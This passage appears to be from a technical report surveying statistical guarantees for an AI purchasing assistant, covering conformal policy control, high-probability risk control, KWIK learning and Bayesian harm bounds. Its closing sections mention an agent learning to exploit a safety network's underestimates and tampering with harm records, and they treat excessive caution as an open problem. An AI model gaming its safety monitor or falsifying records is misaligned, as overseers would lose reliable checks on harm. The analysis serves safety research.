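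*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) uses this weighting for an assistant that chooses actions from the prediction sets themselves. For each order, the assistant picks the supplier whose set has the best worst-case rating. The chosen supplier's set can then have less than 90% coverage, even if each supplier's set has 90% coverage across all orders. Suppose a set misses only when the manager's rating is lower than every rating in it. Each miss makes the supplier look better than it is, so the assistant is more likely to choose that supplier. If the two suppliers' misses fall on different orders, the chosen supplier's set could miss on 20% of orders.

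Zheng and Jin solve this by splitting the data. The assistant chooses its policy using one part, then calibrates the sets on another part without changing which supplier it would pick. The 90% coverage then applies to the manager's rating of the supplier the assistant picks.

### When the policy depends on earlier answers

An assistant that keeps learning changes its policy after each answer, so its earlier answers help determine the next request. Researchers call this *feedback covariate shift*, and simple density ratios don't correct for it.

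Suppose the assistant's first request is equally likely to be for stationery or a machine. If it is for stationery, the second is for a machine with probability 80%. If it is for a machine, the second is for another machine with probability 40%. The assistant ends up with one request of each kind. The order "stationery, machine" had probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and "machine, stationery" had probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the machine came last with probability 4/7, or 57%. If stationery came first, the density ratios of the second policy give 80% instead, because they are calculated as if the second policy would have been the same after a different first request.

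*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* gives the correct weights, which are computed by summing the probabilities of every possible order of the data. Twenty answers and one new request can be ordered in about 5 × 10¹⁹ ways, so an assistant has to approximate the weights.

Even with exact weights, the assistant can't try many policies on the same data and keep the boldest one that looks safe, because that policy may look safe only by chance. The same problem arises when choosing the best of several predictors.

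### Calibrating the limit on a policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make the choice of policy part of the calibration. Their method starts with a safe policy, such as the clerk's, and an optimised policy that nobody has tested. It places an order with a probability proportional to

min(optimised probability, β × safe probability).

A very small β reproduces the clerk, and a very large one reproduces the optimised policy. The user states an acceptable risk, and the method finds a β to match.

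Suppose the manager has judged 1,000 of the clerk's orders. She refused 18 of the 900 ordinary orders, 4 of the 90 bargains and 6 of the 10 second-hand machines. The optimised policy would choose these three kinds 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, and the manager will tolerate a refusal rate of 10%.

| β | Ordinary | Bargains | Machines | Estimated refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small (the clerk) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 2.9% |
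| 1 | 67% | 30% | 3% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 36% | 55% | 9% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 36% | 54% | 11% | 10.5% |
| 50 (the optimised policy) | 20% | 30% | 50% | 35.0% |

To estimate each refusal rate, the assistant weights the clerk's orders by their density ratios. It also adds one imaginary order refused by the manager and gives it the largest weight any order could have. This order plays the same role as the worst-case loss in conformal risk control. The assistant tries the values of β from lowest to highest and stops at the first failure. If it tries only whole numbers, it uses β = 5.

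The assistant can follow the resulting policy by *rejection sampling*. It draws an order from the optimised policy and keeps it with probability

min(1, β × safe probability / optimised probability).

With β = 5, this means keeping every ordinary order and bargain but only one machine in ten, and drawing again after each rejection. This sampling happens when the assistant acts, so the manager can change her tolerance without anyone retraining the optimised policy. If β is small, drawing from the clerk's policy and rejecting some of those orders takes fewer attempts.

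The theorem bounds the expected loss by

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where α is the stated tolerance and B is the largest possible loss. The number ε measures how much β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration point replaces another. With α = 10%, B = 1 and ε = 2%, the bound is 11.8%. The loss doesn't have to rise steadily with β, and the theorem makes no assumption about how anyone trained the optimised policy.

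The bound holds on average over calibration samples, so a particular sample can mislead the assistant. If the manager had happened to refuse only three of the clerk's ten machines, the assistant would have chosen β = 11. If her true refusal rate for such machines is 60%, she would then refuse about 14% of the assistant's orders.

The experiment closest to the assistant's problem used a small language model to design 32-token sequences in a synthetic test that imitates the design of biological molecules. Sequences that break the test's rules are worthless, and without a limit on the policy, more than 80% of the model's sequences soon broke them. Prinster and colleagues could hold this rate to a chosen tolerance. Tolerances above 60%, which would be far too high for purchasing, slightly improved the results because the model wasted fewer attempts.

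In a second experiment, a learner chose which data to collect from three datasets, on robot arms, aerofoils and healthcare use. The method kept violations of an artificial constraint at the 20% target while the learner's prediction error fell. The error sometimes fell further than it did without the constraint. Neither experiment used a person's judgments to decide what counted as a violation.

A third experiment applied a related method to medical answers written by GPT-3.5. The method removed claims with low confidence scores, and the loss was the share of remaining claims that were false, which is non-monotone. Over 25 random splits, the average loss stayed at or below the target at every level tested, and the method kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives.

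### What policy control takes for granted

The safe policy's true risk must be at most α, which the assistant can check with an ordinary held-out test. For the clerk's 28 refusals in 1,000 orders, the exact 95% upper bound is 3.8%, well below 10%. If no available policy meets the manager's tolerance, she has to raise the tolerance or find a safer starting policy.

Like a quantilizer, the method can make rare orders more common but can't introduce new ones. If the clerk never buys second-hand machines, the assistant won't either. A language model used as the safe policy gives nearly every text some small probability, so it rules out fewer orders. But the calibration sample may still contain no orders like those the new policy favours.

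Finally, the environment must be stationary, meaning that the mix of situations the assistant faces and the way the world responds to each action stay the same. Prinster and colleagues argue that the assistant's policy is then the only source of change, and the assistant knows exactly how its policy differs from the old one. They suggest recalibrating if the mix of situations drifts.

### From an average to a high probability

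A manager who uses one calibrated policy for months may want a guarantee about that policy rather than one that holds only on average. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim to keep the probability that the risk exceeds α to at most δ in each round.

One method estimates the risk of each policy on a finite list of candidates. It then adds a margin to every estimate, large enough to cover the largest underestimate on the list with probability 1 − δ. As with the union bound, the assistant can choose any candidate whose estimate plus margin is at most α. If no candidate qualifies, it uses a policy known to be safe.

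To find the margin, the assistant multiplies each data point's contribution to the estimation error by a random number from a normal distribution and records the largest error across the candidates. It repeats this many times and takes a high percentile of these largest errors. The candidates' errors tend to be correlated, so this margin can be smaller than the one from the union bound.

Guo and colleagues also replace the sum over all possible orders of the data with a table that has a row for each round's policy and a column for each data point. They rescale the rows and columns until each adds up to 1, then use the last row as the weights. In the example with one stationery request and one machine, this gives the machine a 67% chance of having come last. The correct chance is 57%, and simple density ratios give 80%.

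The stronger guarantee is only *asymptotic*, meaning it holds in the limit as the number of observations grows. The original method has a finite-sample theorem, but Guo and colleagues point out that it requires exact weights, which require too much computation after many rounds. In practice, both methods rely on approximations that their guarantees don't fully cover.

The experiments at least support the distinction between a guarantee that holds on average and one that holds with high probability. Guo and colleagues repeated the test on medical answers with 1,000 random splits and δ = 20%. Their method kept the share of false claims within the target often enough, while the earlier method kept more claims but exceeded the target too often. A third method, based on Hoeffding-style inequalities, was also reliable but removed many more claims. The new method also met its targets in tests on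 cancer diagnosis, stock selection and safety questions, though the policies in the safety tests didn't depend on earlier answers.

### When people react to the policy

The assumption of a stationary environment can fail because people respond to what the assistant does. Vendors might raise their prices once they notice that it approves anything under $500. The clerk's old orders contain no evidence of this response, and knowing its own policy doesn't help the assistant predict it.

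*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with a self-driving car and a pedestrian. The car predicts the pedestrian's path and stays out of a zone around the predicted path. The size of the zone affects how the car drives, which affects how the pedestrian walks, which affects how large the zone needs to be.

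Their solution is to change the policy in small steps. Suppose the car starts with a known safe zone of two metres, and 90% of the pedestrians it observes stay within 1.2 metres of the predicted path. If its next driving plan could shift a pedestrian's path by at most 0.3 metres, a zone of 1.5 metres plus an allowance for sampling error is enough. The car then collects new data and repeats the process.

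The 0.3 metres comes from a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much people's behaviour can change for a given change in policy. As with the smoothness condition in Gauthier and colleagues' work on consumers, past observations can't confirm that this limit is high enough. A pedestrian's movements may well change gradually with a car's speed, but vendors who discover a loophole could all change their behaviour in the same week.

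### Treating whole domains as the sample

To extend a guarantee to a new group of people or a new kind of question, the assistant can treat each group or kind of question as a single data point. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) calls each of these a *domain* and assumes that domains are drawn at random from a larger collection. Answers can follow a different distribution in every domain, as long as the next domain is exchangeable with those already seen.

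Andrews and colleagues collected 44 domains from 14 papers in experimental economics. Each domain was a pool of subjects who had valued lotteries with two possible prizes. The task was to predict a person's *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount of money they consider as good as the lottery. Andrews and colleagues fitted each method to one pool and tested it on another, for all 44 × 43 = 1,892 ordered pairs. They used the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the errors as a forecast interval for the error on a new pool.

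To see why this works, add the new pool to the list. There are now 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs, and exchangeability makes the error of interest equally likely to be any of them. The analyst has seen only 1,892, so the proof assumes the worst about the other 88. With n domains, r of them used for fitting, and τ as the upper percentile, the interval contains the new error with probability at least

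2τ(n − r)/(n + 1) − 1.

For n = 44, r = 1 and τ = 0.95, this is 81%. The guarantee requires no theory of how people value lotteries, although the method being tested may use one.

One of the methods was *cumulative prospect theory*, an economic model in which people distort probabilities and value money unevenly. With some parameter values, they treat a 1% chance like a 9% chance. Another was a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and has no built-in theory of choice. When Andrews and colleagues fitted and tested the methods on the same pool, the random forest had a lower error than prospect theory in 38 of the 44 pools, but prospect theory's error was only 6% higher on average.

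For new pools, they divided each error by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted to the new pool's own answers. A value of 1 means that a method fitted to other people's answers predicted as well as the best method fitted to the new pool. The 81% intervals for this *normalised transfer error* were 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both methods could nearly match the best method, but the random forest could have a much larger error than prospect theory.

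The random forest's weakness was mainly with new questions rather than new groups of people. The difference between the methods nearly disappeared when the lotteries stayed the same. One of the papers covered 30 countries and used the same 27 lotteries in 29 of them and 23 lotteries in the other. Across these 30 pools, Andrews and colleagues found almost identical 78% forecast intervals for the methods' transfer errors.

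A simplified example from the paper shows why. Suppose someone values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree trained only on this answer predicts $3 for every lottery. An expected-utility model can fit the same answer by assuming that the person dislikes risk. For a lottery that pays $20 with probability 10% and $10 otherwise, which a person values at $11, the tree still predicts $3, but the expected-utility model predicts about $10.80.

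Andrews and colleagues could also predict much of the random forest's disadvantage from the lotteries alone. Its error was especially high when every lottery in the training pool had the same two prizes. The predicted ratio of its error to prospect theory's was 5.5 for those pools and 1.4 for the others.

These results support using a structured model of a person for questions unlike those in the sample, as in the Danish study of car taxes. They show that even an imperfect theory can capture how answers to different questions are related. A more flexible predictor may have to learn those relationships from examples, and its disadvantage was smaller when Andrews and colleagues trained on three pools instead of one. The results don't show that prospect theory is correct, and its error on a new pool could still be more than twice the best achievable.

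A company could use the same method to predict how well an assistant fitted to one department would do in another. The guarantee depends on the number of departments, not on how many requests each has answered. With five departments instead of 44, the 81% would fall to 27%. The company could also treat each kind of purchase as a domain, and second-hand machinery as one more draw from the collection. That assumption would be reasonable if new kinds of purchase appeared more or less at random, but less so if the company turned to second-hand machinery because it was running out of money.

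Andrews and colleagues can relax the assumption given a limit on how unusual the new domain may be. Suppose each kind of domain is between half and twice as likely to come next as it was to be in the sample. The analyst must then use the widest interval that any reweighting within those limits would produce, and the guaranteed coverage falls from 81% to 70%. Andrews and colleagues found that, in this kind of worst-case comparison, the upper limit for prospect theory's error was never higher than the random forest's, however large they made the allowed ratio.

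### Asking whenever the candidates disagree

An assistant that can't assume anything about where requests come from can still avoid mistakes by asking the manager whenever it is unsure. In *"knows what it knows" learning*, questions arrive in an arbitrary sequence, and for each one the learner must either make a good prediction or report that it doesn't know, in which case it sees the person's answer.

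Arbital explains the idea with 100 experts, at least one of whom makes good predictions. In a simple version, each expert is a fixed rule for approving or refusing requests, and one of the rules matches the manager exactly. The assistant acts only if all the remaining experts agree, and otherwise asks her. Each answer rules out at least one expert. The assistant therefore asks at most 99 questions and never makes a mistake, even if someone chooses a million requests to confuse it.

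If the experts give probabilities, the assistant makes a prediction when the probabilities from the experts that have done well so far are within ε of each other. It needs more questions to discredit an expert in this case, because one surprising answer doesn't prove that a probability was wrong.

The guarantee relies entirely on the good expert. Suppose none of the 100 rules depends on whether a machine is second-hand, and all of them approve a second-hand machine that the manager would refuse. The rules agree, so the assistant orders the machine without asking. It can repeat this mistake indefinitely because it never gets the manager's answer, which would correct it. Randomly checking some of its decisions would reveal the problem, but only after it had started making mistakes.

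Arbital also notes that such guarantees are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors. In the conjunction example from the start of the report, the manager might approve only one exact combination of ten yes-or-no facts. For every other combination, there is a rule that approves it alone, and refusing one combination doesn't eliminate the rules for the others. The assistant may therefore have to ask about all 1,023 other combinations, or more than a billion with 30 facts. For those 30 facts, a PAC learner needs only about 720 random queries for a 5% error rate with 95% confidence, because it can ignore rules that differ from the true one on very few requests.

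### Bounds that depend on the prior

A Bayesian learner can consider many more theories by giving them different prior probabilities. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use this idea to bound the probability that an action causes harm. Their results build on 2022 work by Michael Cohen and colleagues.

The assistant starts with a list of theories, each of which gives a probability for every observation and for harm from every action. It updates the theories' probabilities as data arrive and ranks the theories from most to least likely. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least c times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It doesn't take an action if any of the theories it kept gives a probability of harm from that action above a chosen limit.

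Let P* be the prior probability of the true theory. If c is less than δP*, the true theory stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof resembles the gambling argument behind confidence sequences. Data from the true theory can temporarily count against it, but the reciprocal of its posterior probability never grows on average. The chance that the reciprocal ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δP*, which is enough to keep it on the shortlist.

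If the true theory is on the shortlist, the highest probability of harm under any shortlisted theory is at least the true probability. This holds even if the data aren't independent and the assistant is considering an action unlike any it has tried. It also holds for every person whose true theory has prior probability P*, not just on average over the prior.

However, the assistant has to choose c without knowing P*. With 100 equally likely theories and δ = 5%, c must be below 0.0005, so a theory stays on the shortlist until it is about 2,000 times less likely than all the theories ranked above it combined. If the true theory has a prior probability of one in a billion, c must be below 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The shortlist may then contain many strange theories, and the assistant won't act if even one of them predicts disaster.

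If the prior gives the true theory no weight, the guarantee no longer holds. For independent data from a fixed distribution, the posterior then tends to concentrate on the theories statistically closest to the truth. These theories could describe everyday purchases very well and still be wrong about a rare, harmful purchase.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simulated game with ten possible actions. The agent earned rewards, but any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. There were 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, and the true one was always among them. When c was close to 0, the agent rejected almost every action and earned little. When c was close to 1, it often set off the explosion. Values in between did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions. For δ = 5%, the theorem requires c to be below about 0.00005, so the guarantee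 applies only to the most cautious settings.

Bengio and colleagues list this excessive caution as an open problem, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might reduce it. Another open problem is computing the shortlist, since realistic sets contain far too many theories to check one by one. A neural network could approximate the calculation, but the agent might then learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

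The theories also have to agree about what counts as harm. Suppose one theory describes when harm occurs and another describes when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, both make the same predictions, so the data favour neither. If the records become inaccurate, the data will favour the second theory, even though the first is the one that matters. With a small enough c, both stay on the shortlist until the first failure. The assistant can then refuse actions that would tamper with the records, provided that tampering is harm under the first theory.
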